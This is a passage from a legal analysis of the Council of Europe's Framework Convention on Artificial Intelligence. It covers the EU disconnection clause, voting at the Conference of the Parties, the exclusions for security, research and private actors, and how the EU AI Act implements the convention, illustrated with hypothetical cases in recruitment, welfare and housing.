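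The Council of Europe's July draft also barred the EU and its member states from using the article on dispute settlement against each other. Two member states could not use it against each other either if their dispute concerned EU law. Negotiators had provisionally agreed almost the same rule four months earlier for the EU's accession to the European Convention on Human Rights.

After the second reading, the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) brought back the savings clause without a condition and put the whole article in brackets. The EU clause had not been in brackets in July, so negotiators had evidently reopened it. They finished in March 2024, and the version that the Council of Europe then sent to its ministers restored both conditions, added the sentence on other parties that follow EU rules, and dropped the exemption from the article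 on disputes.

The drafts do not record who asked for these changes. The conditions protect countries outside the EU, and 11 states outside the Council of Europe had joined the talks, including the United States, Japan and Canada. The EU gave up little by accepting the conditions, since it had operated under the same ones since 2005. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein had the most to gain from the added sentence.

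### Why the EU joined alone

In June 2024 the European Commission proposed that only the EU should sign the convention. It argued that the EU's competence was exclusive because the convention and the AI Act had the same scope, including their exclusions for national security, defence and research. It also said the convention was fully compatible with EU law. The two claims are consistent under the Lugano opinion, in which the Court of Justice found that a treaty could affect an EU regulation even where the two had identical articles.

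An EU member state that wanted to join the AI Convention in its own right had one good argument. The Court of Justice had accepted in 1993 that the EU's competence need not be exclusive where a treaty and EU law both set only minimum standards. Article 22 of the convention lets parties grant wider protection, and the Commission itself called the convention a common minimum standard.

The AI Act generally sets uniform rules rather than minimum ones. If Germany joined the convention separately and used Article 22 to demand more of developers than the AI Act does, it could break EU law. The argument for letting member states join separately is stronger for Article 5 of the convention, which covers judicial independence and the separation of powers, because EU law regulates those subjects much less fully. That probably doesn't change the result, since the Court of Justice asks only whether EU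 rules cover the area "to a large extent".

The European Parliament gave its consent on 11 March 2026, and the Council of the European Union approved the convention, with some reluctance, on 21 April. The Council insisted that the division of powers be assessed afresh for each future agreement, including those on AI, and called it "of the utmost importance" that member states keep a direct and active role. Each member state may send one representative to the Conference of the Parties as part of the EU delegation.

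On 23 October 2026, Verdragenbank listed 21 signatories, of which only the EU had ratified. The other 20 are states outside the EU. Fifteen of them belong to the Council of Europe, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, and the other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by Council of Europe states. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not towards the three, so at least four more signatories must ratify. Under Article 30, the convention then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if four states had ratified on 24 October 2026, it could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027. Until the convention is in force, Article 27 binds nobody, including the EU.

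### Four pairs

Once the convention is in force, Article 27's effect will depend on which two parties are dealing with each other. The following examples assume that all signatories have ratified.

The convention applies in full between the EU and the United Kingdom, because the United Kingdom left the EU in 2020. If the EU stopped requiring risk assessments for recruitment software, the United Kingdom could complain that the EU was in breach of Article 16, which requires parties to have measures for identifying and reducing the risks of AI systems. The EU could not reply that its own law allowed the exemption. Article 27(1) would still let the two sides use their older agreements, subject to its condition. Some EU rules on goods still apply in Northern Ireland, so the last sentence of Article 27(2) might cover part of the relationship.

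Norway and Iceland are not EU members, but the last sentence of Article 27 covers both. If a Norwegian authority discovered that software for detecting benefit fraud, also used in Iceland, wrongly flagged immigrants, Article 25 would require the two countries to exchange useful information "as appropriate". If an EU rule binding both countries had its own procedure for such warnings, they would have to use that procedure. Otherwise they would follow the convention.

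EU legislation does not automatically bind Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, the EEA countries outside the EU. A joint committee must first add each act to the EEA Agreement. The EU's data protection regulation has applied in all three countries since 2018, so the sentence already covers some EU law there. It covers the AI Act only from the date the Act takes effect in those countries, and only the parts they adopt.

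Article 27 is ambiguous about which rules govern relations between the EU and Norway. The first sentence of paragraph 2 guarantees the convention's full application with "other Parties", and the last sentence also calls countries such as Norway "other Parties". On that reading, Norway can insist on the whole convention when it deals with the EU, and the last sentence governs only the non-EU EEA countries' relations with one another. But "the same applies" suggests that Norway is treated as an EU member wherever EU rules bind it, so both sides would apply those rules.

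The second, wider reading seems better. The explanatory report ties the sentence to participation in the internal market, which Norway shares with the EU and its members as well as with Iceland. On the narrower reading, the sentence would cover only three pairs of countries, out of 210 pairs among the 21 signatories. The EU itself would add three more pairs on the wider reading. The ambiguity will rarely matter while the two sides follow the same rules and those rules meet the convention's standard. It would matter if Norway thought an EU rule fell short of that standard.

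France and Germany have not signed the convention, so they have no obligations to each other as parties to it. They must still comply with it as a matter of EU law, because treaties that the EU concludes bind its members. The first sentence of paragraph 2, which the Commission had requested in 2022, therefore applies to nobody. Although written for EU members, paragraph 2 can for now affect only countries outside the EU and perhaps their dealings with the EU.

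If France and Germany joined, they would have to apply EU rules to each other, subject to the two conditions. This would matter most for reciprocal duties, such as exchanging information about a dangerous system. Germany would still have a duty to the other parties to regulate the developer in Munich properly.

### Twenty-seven votes

Whether France and Germany join may depend on the voting rules of the Conference of the Parties. The convention leaves these to the conference's rules of procedure, which the parties must adopt by consensus within 12 months of the convention's entry into force. The EU wants 27 votes, one for each member state. The table shows how much difference this would make if every other party had one vote.

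| Parties | EU with one vote | EU with 27 votes |
|---|---|---|
| The EU and four states, the minimum for entry into force | 1 of 5 (20%) | 27 of 31 (87%) |
| The EU and the 20 states that have signed | 1 of 21 (5%) | 27 of 47 (57%) |
| The EU, the 19 other Council of Europe states and the 11 other states that negotiated | 1 of 31 (3%) | 27 of 57 (47%) |

The EU argues that its votes should reflect its weight in the Council of Europe, where its members hold 27 of the 46 seats. With one vote, it would have the same voting power as San Marino despite legislating for 27 countries.

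Other parties can cite the explanatory report, which says the conference ensures "equal participation of all Parties" in making decisions. They can also cite the draft of December 2023, in which the secretariat proposed giving the EU as many votes as it had member states that were parties to the convention, and barring it from voting whenever those states voted themselves. Since no member state has joined, that formula would give the EU no votes. The negotiators dropped the proposal, so the final text supports neither side.

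The parties must adopt the rules by consensus, so any party can block rules that give the EU 27 votes, and the EU can block rules that give it only one. The convention does not provide for a failure to agree by the deadline.

If the EU does not get its 27 votes, the Commission is to propose that the member states join as well. The EU would first have to empower them to do so, because its competence is exclusive. The other parties could not stop them from joining, because Article 30 opens the convention to every member of the Council of Europe, including all 27 EU states. This gives the EU a strong bargaining position, since if other governments refused it 27 votes on its own, the EU and its members could soon have 27 votes together under the usual arrangement.

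The fallback would be slow because all 27 EU members would have to ratify under their own procedures. With the EU, its members and the 20 other signatories, the convention would have 48 parties and 1,128 pairs of parties. EU rules would apply within the 351 pairs of EU members, or 31% of the total. But non-EU parties would gain 27 governments that answered to them directly. Norway, for example, could ask Germany to report on German authorities instead of relying on a single report from the EU.

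The votes matter less than the percentages suggest because the conference's recommendations are not binding. The EU would still count as one party toward the majority of parties needed to request a meeting, and every party must accept an amendment. But the conference can recommend how to interpret the convention, including Article 27, so a majority could decide what the EU's own conditions mean.

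### Who could enforce the conditions

If the EU exempted recruitment software and the United Kingdom thought this defeated the convention's object and purpose, Article 29 would require them to seek a settlement through negotiation "or any other peaceful means of their choice". No court or arbitrator could hear the dispute unless both agreed. The zero draft mentioned arbitration and the International Court of Justice, but these also required agreement, so parties outside the EU lost little when the negotiators removed those options.

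The United Kingdom could take the matter to the Conference of the Parties, which can help with a friendly settlement. According to the explanatory report, this too requires mutual consent, and the conference has only an advisory role. The conference can also issue a general recommendation interpreting the conditions, which parties should take into account in good faith. If it decided by consensus, the EU could block a recommendation with a single vote. If it decided by simple majority and only the present signatories had joined, the EU could use its 27 votes to pass its own interpretation over the objections of all 20 states.

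Article 29, on disputes, would technically let France bring a complaint against Germany if both joined, because the final text does not exempt EU members from it. But EU law forbids them to take disputes about EU law to an outside tribunal, and Article 29 gives no tribunal jurisdiction without their agreement. The missing exemption therefore threatens the EU less than the European Court of Human Rights' power to hear cases between states, which the Court of Justice objected to in 2014.

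The convention has no independent expert body like GRETA, which visits countries and publishes its own findings. Each party must report to the conference within two years of becoming a party. The conference decides the format, so it could require the EU to list the rules that it and its members apply under Article 27 and to explain any that fall below the convention's standard. This would provide much of the transparency that CAHDI called for in 2008, and the conference could arrange it without amending the treaty. The conference may also suggest to the Committee of Ministers how to bring in outside experts.

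Each party must also have independent domestic bodies to oversee compliance with the convention's obligations "as given effect by the Parties". A German authority would therefore normally check whether a company had followed the AI Act, not whether the AI Act satisfied the convention.

The Court of Justice has more power over the EU's rules than any of these bodies. Since treaties the EU has joined rank above its legislation, a national court could ask the Court of Justice whether an exemption in the AI Act is compatible with the convention. The Court could interpret the exemption narrowly, as it interpreted the asylum directive in line with the Istanbul Convention. It would be less likely to strike the exemption down, because many of the convention's duties require only "appropriate" or "adequate" measures.

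If the member states joined, a government defending the exemption could argue that Article 27 gives EU rules priority between them. The claimant would then have to show that the exemption prejudiced the convention's object and purpose, which is harder than showing that it did not meet Article 16.

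## The AI Convention's exclusions for national security, research, private companies and federal states

Every party can use the exclusions in Article 3, whereas the EU clause in Article 27 affects only parties that apply EU rules. The exclusions do not replace the convention with other rules, and a government can rely on them against all the other parties.

### National security and defence

Under Article 3(2) of the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Council of the EU, 2024), a party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". The paragraph adds an "understanding" that these activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the party's democratic institutions.

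The national security exemption depends on the purpose of an activity, regardless of who carries it out. Suppose a Norwegian company sells software that ranks job applicants. If Norway's intelligence service uses it to vet recruits, Norway may leave that use out of the convention, even if a contractor runs the software. If a supermarket uses the same software, the exemption does not apply. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, ordinary police work stays within the convention unless national security is at stake.

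The convention does not define national security or appoint anyone to check a government's claim that it is at stake. Parties must report on how they apply the convention to public bodies and private companies, but not on what they exclude for security reasons. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, the Icelandic parliamentarian who examined the draft for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, gave this as one reason for rejecting the exemption.

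The December draft (Council of Europe, 2023) had four versions of the national security exclusion. Three covered only "essential" security interests, and applied only "if" the activities complied with international law. The fourth would have let each party take the measures "that it determines are necessary". The final text left out that phrase, but it also left out "essential" and replaced "if" with "with the understanding that".

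Under the earlier "if" versions, a government whose surveillance software violated human rights law would have lost the exemption and so breached the AI Convention too. Under the final wording, it could argue in a dispute that the exemption still holds and that it has breached only the human rights treaty.

A separate paragraph, Article 3(4), excludes national defence without conditions: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The drafters took the phrase from the Council of Europe's founding statute. The December proposal had referred to AI systems "used for purposes pertaining to national defence", which is probably narrower. For example, software that an army uses to sort applications for kitchen jobs arguably relates to national defence, but it is harder to say that the software is used for a defence purpose.

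A party may choose to apply the convention to its security services, but defence is outside the convention's scope for all parties. Other law still applies in both areas. For example, if the Norwegian army rejected an applicant because of her ethnicity, she could rely on the European Convention on Human Rights, which has no general exemption for the armed forces.

### Research before release

Article 3(3) excludes research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention therefore does not apply if the Oslo company tests its unfinished software on invented CVs, but it does if the company tests it on real applicants and an employer acts on the rankings. Training the software on real people's CVs without their knowledge is a harder case, because it affects their privacy but may not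 count as "testing or similar activities".

The research exclusion also protects a company much less once its product is on sale. The explanatory report states that released systems should in principle comply with the convention, "including in regard to their design and development". The Oslo company could not defend a biased ranking method by saying that it chose the method while the software was still a research project.

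The duty to exchange information under Article 25 still covers risks "that have arisen in research contexts". If Norwegian researchers found that a popular way of building AI systems reliably disadvantaged women, Norway should tell the other parties.

The final research exemption is narrower than one of the December options, which would have exempted any research that complied with a party's domestic law. Under that option, a government with weak rules could have exempted almost everything. The final text follows the other two options, which brought risky testing under the convention, and limits the exemption to unreleased systems. Amnesty International still asked the Council of Europe to drop the exemption.

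### The choice over private companies

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to private actors "acting on their behalf", such as a company working under a government contract. For other private actors, Article 3(1)(b) requires parties only to "address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the convention's object and purpose. Each party must declare whether it will do this by applying Chapters II to VI, which contain the convention's main duties, or by taking "other appropriate measures".

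Earlier drafts did not offer this choice. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vladislava Stoyanova, a legal scholar at Lund University, traces the changes. The drafts of June 2022 and January 2023 covered AI activities "regardless of whether" public or private actors carried them out. They also gave people specific rights, such as human review of a decision. The July 2023 draft dropped the direct coverage of private companies and most of those rights.

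By December three options were left. Option A did not distinguish between public and private actors. Option B applied the convention to public authorities and required parties to take "appropriate steps" about private ones. Option C covered both but let parties deal with private companies "progressively". According to Ævarsdóttir, the version that went to the last meeting added opt-outs for countries that wanted to exclude companies. The drafting group, which was open only to potential parties, then produced the system of declarations too late for the full committee to discuss it properly. In return, the negotiators added the duty to report on private companies as well as public bodies.

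Official documents do not show what each government wanted. Stoyanova asked the committee's secretariat, which replied in April 2025 that the governments' positions were not public. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* cites press reports that the United States had asked for closed drafting sessions to keep these positions private. Statewatch also published early comments by some governments. Several delegations wanted the treaty to cover companies, but the British comments did not ask for this.

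The best account of the compromise over private companies comes from interviews in Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*. The United States wanted the treaty to regulate only public uses of AI, because Congress was still debating its own approach and the Biden administration did not want the treaty to get ahead of it. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom also pressed for flexibility. In January 2024 the EU was preparing to resist a carve-out for companies, according to a Euractiv headline in CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), but it later gave way. Hoxtell explains that the EU gave up little, since the AI Act would regulate companies there whatever the treaty required.

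The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* reproduces the declarations made by October 2026. Norway declared when it signed that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private companies. The EU declared when it ratified that it would do the same through the AI Act. Ukraine, which signed on 15 May 2025, chose "other appropriate measures". The other 18 signatories have not made a declaration and can wait until they ratify to do so.

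Norway's declaration does not depend on what others do, so once both countries are parties, Norway will owe Ukraine more than Ukraine owes Norway. But parties can amend their declarations at any time, and the text does not prevent a party from moving to the weaker option. Under the general law of treaties, a state can normally make a reservation only when it joins. The convention bans almost all reservations, yet Article 3(1)(b) lets a government reduce its commitment by letter years after joining.

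It is hard to tell how much difference the choice makes. The explanatory report accepts administrative and even voluntary measures for addressing the risks from companies. It is nearly as flexible about Chapters II to VI, which is partly why Stoyanova finds the two options hard to distinguish. In practice, they probably differ in what a government has to cover. Norway must deal with each subject in those chapters, including remedies and risk assessment, while Ukraine can decide which measures would address the risks, as long as they conform with the convention's object and purpose.

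### The federal clause

A country must make a reservation to use Article 33, the AI Convention's federal clause. The convention must still apply to the central government. Where a provision falls within the powers of the constituent states and the constitution does not oblige them to legislate, the central government need only inform them of the provision "with its favourable opinion" and encourage them to act.

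The December 2023 draft had only a heading for the federal clause, marked "to be drafted", and a bracketed ban on all reservations. The drafters noted that reservations should in principle be unnecessary. The final text allows only the reservation under the federal clause. The explanatory report compares this clause with similar ones in the 1951 Refugee Convention and the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, and requires any variation to be based on the country's constitution or other fundamental principles about the division of powers.

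Only a "State" can make the reservation for federal states, so the EU cannot, although its members also divide powers with a central authority. Four signatories have federal systems: Bosnia and Herzegovina, Canada, Switzerland and the United States. None had made the reservation by October 2026, but they can still do so when they ratify.

### One recruiter in three places

Suppose the convention is in force and Norway, Ukraine and the United States have ratified it. A woman applies for a warehouse job through a private recruitment agency, whose software ranks her near the bottom because she spent four years at home with her children.

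Norway has promised to apply Chapters II to VI of the convention to private companies. It must therefore have measures that protect equality between women and men when companies use AI, and measures for assessing the risks of the software, with testing before first use "where appropriate". If a private agency uses AI software in a decision about a woman, and the software can significantly affect human rights, the agency's records must be good enough for her to contest the decision, and she must have somewhere to complain. Her claim would be under Norwegian law, because the convention binds Norway and not the agency. If Norway had no such law or procedure, another party to the convention could raise the matter with Norway, but she could not take it to a court under the convention.

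Ukraine's government must address the risk of biased recruitment software, but it could try to do so with guidance or a voluntary code for recruiters, and would have to explain its approach in its first report. The convention does not specifically require Ukraine to make the recruitment agency keep records that would help the applicant contest the decision. Ukraine's other human rights obligations still apply, since Article 3(1)(b) forbids a party to use its choice of approach to limit them. If the agency were recruiting for a ministry in Kyiv, the convention would apply to it in full because it would be acting on behalf of a public authority. The convention would not apply in territory occupied by Russia, which Ukraine has excluded in a separate declaration.

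Suppose the United States chose "other appropriate measures" for private companies and also made the federal reservation. It could point to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which already forbids employers and employment agencies to discriminate on the basis of sex. The explanatory report accepts existing anti-discrimination law as a way to carry out the convention, so Congress might not have to pass anything new. If further rules, such as a duty to tell applicants about hiring software, fell within the powers of a state such as Ohio, the federal government would only have to recommend them to that state.

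The reservation would make more difference if the applicant were seeking a job with the Ohio state government. Under the explanatory report, public authorities include regional bodies, so without a reservation the United States would have to ensure that Ohio followed the whole convention. The reservation would limit that duty to what federal power allowed. Federal discrimination law covers state employers too, but Ohio could decide for itself on matters within its own powers. The reservation therefore weakens the convention's duties for public bodies, which the other compromises had left as its strongest part.

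| Who is hiring | Norway | Ukraine | Ohio, with the federal reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company | Chapters II to VI | Other appropriate measures | Other appropriate measures, within federal powers |
| National government | The whole convention | The whole convention | The whole convention |
| State government | No such level | No such level | Federal measures, and encouragement for the rest |
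| Intelligence service, for security vetting | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

### The objections and the defence

In ECNL's *Open Letter to Council of Europe Member States* (2024), published on 5 March, shortly before the final meeting, a group of organisations and experts asked negotiators to cover public and private actors equally and to reject blanket exemptions for security and defence. Karine Caunes of CAIDP, an AI policy organisation, said afterwards that the text did not fully reach "the AI systems that have the greatest impact", meaning those in the private sector. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, had warned that limiting the treaty to public authorities would contradict its purpose.

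In April, Council of Europe parliamentarians adopted an opinion that called the separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole". They thought the convention should reflect the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, which requires states to protect people from abuses by private actors as well as by officials. They called on all member states to apply Chapters II to VI to companies. They also wanted to delete the defence exclusion and replace the security exemption with one based on the strictest December option, which required the AI activities to be "necessary". Ministers adopted the convention a month later without changing Article 3 from the Council of Europe's March draft.

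Defenders of the exclusions can reply that the convention creates no new human rights, so an exclusion does not remove any. The Council of Europe's Conference of International NGOs, an official body that represents civil society, drew the opposite conclusion from the same premise. It argued that if the convention only adapts existing rights to AI, and human rights law already lets governments restrict those rights for security reasons, the security services do not need a further exemption. That seems the better argument, because the convention's value lies in procedures such as risk assessment and independent oversight, and a person whom a security service has secretly profiled has few other ways to find out what went wrong.

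The main argument for the exclusions is that countries outside Europe would have stayed away without them. Hoxtell reports that the Commission and many EU governments, including Germany and France, wanted a treaty that many countries would join rather than a more ambitious one with few parties. Hoxtell expects the exemptions to make the convention less effective but easier to join and adapt.

So far there is modest evidence that this bargain has worked. Of the 11 states outside the Council of Europe that negotiated the Convention, five have signed it, while Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru have not. Nobody can know how many would have signed a stricter text.

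Even if the United States would have refused to regulate companies, the convention did not have to offer every party the same choice. In a letter to Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, civil society groups suggested that the United States take an exception for itself instead of asking others to "sacrifice safeguards they are prepared to establish". Ævarsdóttir would have accepted a similar arrangement, with companies covered unless a party opted out under strict conditions. The negotiators used an opt-out for federal states, which must meet the full duties unless they make a reservation. But they gave every party a free choice over companies, so members of the Council of Europe can also take the weaker option, and one member, Ukraine, already has.

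The argument about attracting countries on other continents explains the security exemption even less well, because European governments wanted one too, as the EU's debate over its negotiating mandate showed. Without the exemption, the convention might have lost European signatures as well as American ones.

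## Carrying out the AI Convention through the EU AI Act

The EU accepted the AI Convention's main duties for private companies as well as public bodies. When the Council approved ratification, it decided to carry out the convention only through EU legislation, so the benefit to people in the EU depends on that legislation.

### What "exclusively" rules out

Under Article 3 of the decision the Council of the European Union adopted on 21 April 2026, the EU must carry out the convention "exclusively" by means of the AI Act and any other EU legislation that bears on the matter. Besides the AI Act, the decision lists two directives against discrimination, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act, and rules on political advertising, product safety and liability for defective products.

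"Exclusively" therefore rules out carrying out the convention through national law. The AI Act generally sets complete rules for selling and using AI systems, and member states can add to them only where the Act allows it. If Germany carried out the convention through its own statute, with stricter requirements for developers, it would bring back the differences between national markets that the Act was meant to remove.

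Carrying out the convention through EU law makes it hard for a member state to make up for a weakness in that law. Once the convention binds both the EU and the United Kingdom, the United Kingdom could hold the EU to it, and the EU could not excuse a breach by citing its own decision to act only through EU legislation. But any gap in that legislation would remain until the EU's legislators closed it.

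Taken literally, the word is too strong. The convention needs courts to hear claims, schools to teach digital skills and authorities to inspect companies, and member states run nearly all of these institutions. Article 3 makes more sense as a rule about who writes the standards that national bodies apply.

The Council's case for exclusive competence does not prove that EU law covers the whole convention. Competence required only that the convention and the AI Act "coincide to a large extent", whereas a party performing a treaty has to meet every duty in it. In its proposal of June 2025, the European Commission described the convention both as "fully consistent" with the AI Act and as covered by it to a large extent. But two laws can be consistent, in the sense that nobody has to break one to obey the other, even if one requires less.

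Under the decision, the Commission is also to avoid discussing national security in the Conference of the Parties, because national security remains each member state's responsibility. The member states have not joined the convention, so a question from Norway about what a French agency treats as national security would probably go unanswered.

### Two declarations

The EU attached two declarations to its ratification. The first concerns private companies and is more qualified than Norway's. In a single sentence, as reproduced by Verdragenbank, Norway promised to apply Chapters II to VI "to activities of private actors". The EU promised to apply those chapters to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU, and to do so "through the implementation of" the AI Act.

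Suppose a developer in Munich builds a system and sells it only in Brazil. The AI Act normally does not apply to a system that nobody sells or uses in the EU, and the EU's declaration does not cover it either. Norway's promise would cover the design work of a Norwegian company in the same position. Article 3 of the convention requires every party to address the risks from private actors, so the EU still has an obligation to the other parties regarding the Munich company, but it has not declared how it will meet it.

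The words "through the implementation of" are harder to interpret. They may only describe how the EU will keep its commitment, or they may limit that commitment to what the AI Act requires. On the second reading, the EU's obligations would shrink whenever it weakened the Act. The first reading is better because the convention bans nearly all reservations, and a declaration that reduced the EU's obligations would amount to one.

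The second declaration applies the convention wherever the EU treaties apply, so the convention covers, for example, a welfare office in Réunion, a French department in the Indian Ocean. Greenland and the Faroe Islands belong to the Danish realm but lie outside the EU, and Denmark has not joined the convention, so no party has accepted it on their behalf.

### Parliament's consent

The European Parliament consented to the convention on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. It could accept or refuse the convention but not amend it, and its resolution attached no conditions. The reasoning is in Parliament's *Recommendation on the draft Council decision* (2026), which two committees had approved in January by 77 votes to 19, with 8 abstentions.

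José Cepeda and Paulo Cunha, the members who drafted it, treated the convention as an international baseline that EU law already exceeded. Their best evidence was the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment, which public bodies must carry out before using certain high-risk systems. They also noted that the AI Act requires people to be able to oversee such systems, while the convention has no explicit rule on this. They valued ratification mainly for its effect outside the EU, since it would anchor the AI Act in a treaty and encourage other countries to adopt similar standards.

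That is a good argument for a treaty meant to get other countries to catch up, but it is weaker as an account of the EU's own compliance. Cepeda and Cunha listed laws that deal with the same subjects as the convention without checking whether each of the convention's duties had a full counterpart in EU law. The rights impact assessment, for instance, does not apply to a private recruiter. They also did not mention that the Commission had proposed changes to the AI Act ten weeks before the committee vote.

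The culture committee added a letter of support, which argued that the convention's principles of legality and accountability reinforced creators' right to decide whether AI companies may train on their work. The convention has no article on copyright, so another party could fairly object that it had never agreed to that interpretation.

### The duties compared

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with the changes marked. The table compares the amended Act with the convention, leaving for later the dates when the Act's duties start.

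| Convention | AI Act | Match |
|---|---|---|
| A way to complain to an authority (Article 14) | Complaint to the national market authority (Article 85) | Close, but only for breaches of the AI Act |
| Enough information to contest a decision, and safeguards for people significantly affected (Articles 14 and 15) | Explanation of decisions based on listed high-risk systems (Article 86) | Nothing for other systems |
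| Managing the risks of AI systems (Article 16) | Risk management for high-risk systems (Article 9) and rights assessments by some users (Article 27) | Partial |
| Assessing the need for bans (Article 16(4)) | Ten banned practices (Article 5) | EU law goes further |
| Independent oversight (Article 26) | National market authorities (Article 70) and the Commission's AI Office | Good on paper |

Article 14 of the convention requires an "effective possibility" of complaining to an authority. Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone who suspects a breach of the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products on sale follow EU rules. The authority must take the complaint into account but does not have to give the complainant a decision. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority must report the outcome, and the complainant can go to court if she hears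 nothing for three months. Article 85 probably meets the convention's modest wording, but it does not help someone harmed by a system on which the AI Act imposes no relevant rule.

The right to an explanation has the same limit. Under Article 86, a person can ask the organisation that used an AI system what part the system played in a decision about her and what the main elements of the decision were, but only if the system is covered by Annex III of the AI Act, which lists uses in eight areas, including recruitment, education, public benefits and policing. The convention's information duty covers any system with the potential to significantly affect human rights, whether or not it is on a list.

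The same difference matters most under Article 16, which requires measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks of AI systems in general. The convention allows parties to grade those measures by how severe and how likely the harm is, and the Commission relies on this when it describes both texts as risk-based. But the AI Act does most of its grading in advance, by sector and purpose. It requires risk management, documentation and testing for listed systems, and mostly leaves such measures to voluntary codes for unlisted ones. The convention would allow light rules for a spam filter, but it less clearly allows a party to have no rules for a system whose effects are serious but whose purpose is not on the list.

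The EU has no difficulty meeting the convention's requirement on bans, which is only that a party assess the need for a ban or moratorium on uses that the party itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The AI Act has banned eight practices since February 2025, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work, and the Commission must keep the list under review. From 2 December 2026, the Act also bans systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent and systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

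Oversight is harder to judge. The AI Act requires national authorities to act independently and impartially, as the convention does. The EU has also promised working oversight bodies, but the legislators gave the "delayed establishment of national competent authorities" as a reason for postponing parts of the Act in 2026. The amendments also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company or group, with some exceptions, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also proposes the EU's AI legislation, promotes the uptake of AI and is to monitor the convention's implementation at EU level. The AI Office can inspect a company as rigorously as any national authority, and the Court of Justice reviews its decisions. But if the shortcoming were in EU legislation rather than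 a company's conduct, the AI Office would have to find fault with the institution it belongs to.

Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, fill part of this gap. Under the amended Article 77, they can obtain documents about an AI system through the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay. They can still ask a company directly where other laws allow it.

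### Where EU law goes further

The convention regulates AI systems but, unlike the AI Act, has no separate rules for the general-purpose models that companies build them on. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of these models to document them and give information to the companies that build on them. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

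Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that, of the 20 jurisdictions they studied, only the EU imposed a binding evaluation duty on model developers. Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law. They left out the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models.

The AI Act's national security exemption is also narrower than the convention's. It covers systems used exclusively for national security, so the Act still applies to software that an intelligence service shares with the ordinary police. The convention lets a party exempt the intelligence service's use of that software.

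Strict rules in one part of the AI Act cannot make up for weak protection elsewhere, because human rights duties, unlike emissions cuts, do not add up to a common total. Strict rules for a model developer do not help someone who has lost a flat because of a system outside Annex III.

### A welfare office's fraud scores

Suppose the convention is in force and the whole AI Act applies. A welfare office in Ghent uses software that scores each benefit recipient's risk of fraud. Inspectors open files on the 500 people with the highest scores, and one inspector stops a woman's payments.

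Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. If the software is on the list, its supplier must manage its risks, check its data and design it so that people can oversee it. Before first using it, the office must assess its effects on fundamental rights and send the results to the market authority. The office must tell the woman that it uses such a system in decisions about her, and explain the system's role if she asks. She can complain to the market authority and, because the software uses personal data, to the data protection authority. She can also challenge the decision in the Belgian courts. Belgian law provides this court remedy, but the remedy fits a broad reading of "exclusively" because EU law requires member states to provide effective remedies in the fields it covers.

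The 2026 amendments allow the office to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find out whether the scores discriminate, if no other data would do and the office meets strict conditions. The new provision does not require such a check. The convention's duty of equality supports running one, but its duty of privacy weighs against using the data.

Together these rules seem to meet Articles 14 to 16 of the convention. The main doubt is whether the software is on the list. The office might argue that the software only selects files and that inspectors decide who is eligible. The AI Act exempts listed systems that only perform preparatory tasks, but not those that profile people, as fraud-scoring software does. The office would therefore have to argue that choosing whom to investigate is not part of evaluating eligibility or reclaiming benefits. A court would probably reject this, since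 the office uses the scores to find payments to stop. The convention would give the court another reason to reject it, because judges interpret EU legislation in line with treaties the EU has joined, as the Court of Justice did with the Istanbul Convention in the Bulgarian asylum case.

### A letting agency outside the list

The EU's position is less secure when a private company uses a system that is not listed in Annex III. Suppose a letting agency in Lisbon ranks applicants for flats with software that predicts how long they will stay and how often they will complain. Annex III covers software that evaluates creditworthiness, but this software does not do that, and private renting is not on the list. The software ranks single parents and people with foreign surnames near the bottom, and one family is rejected 30 times without knowing why.

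The EU has promised to apply the convention's main duties to companies like this one. Yet under the AI Act, the agency does not have to assess the software's effect on applicants, and the supplier does not have to manage its risks. The family has no right to an explanation under Article 86. It can complain under Article 85 only if somebody has broken the Act, for example by using the banned form of social scoring. A prediction based on rental applications probably does not count as that form.

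The family has to rely on other EU law, mainly the GDPR, which requires a company to assess the risks to people's rights before it profiles them systematically and bases significant decisions on the result. The GDPR also restricts decisions made solely by automated means. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score could itself be such a decision if a lender drew strongly on it, and the same reasoning could cover a ranking that the agency follows closely. If so, the family could demand that a person reconsider its application.

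The EU's discrimination law has more gaps. The race equality directive of 2000 covers housing, so it would help an applicant whom the software marked down for ethnic origin. The second directive the Council lists, on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, covers only employment. If the software ranked a Muslim applicant lower because of her headscarf, she would have to rely on Portuguese law to prove religious discrimination. Article 10 of the convention refers to the prohibition of discrimination in applicable international and domestic law. Portuguese law is therefore relevant to whether the EU has met that article, even though Article 3 of the Council's decision refers only to EU law.

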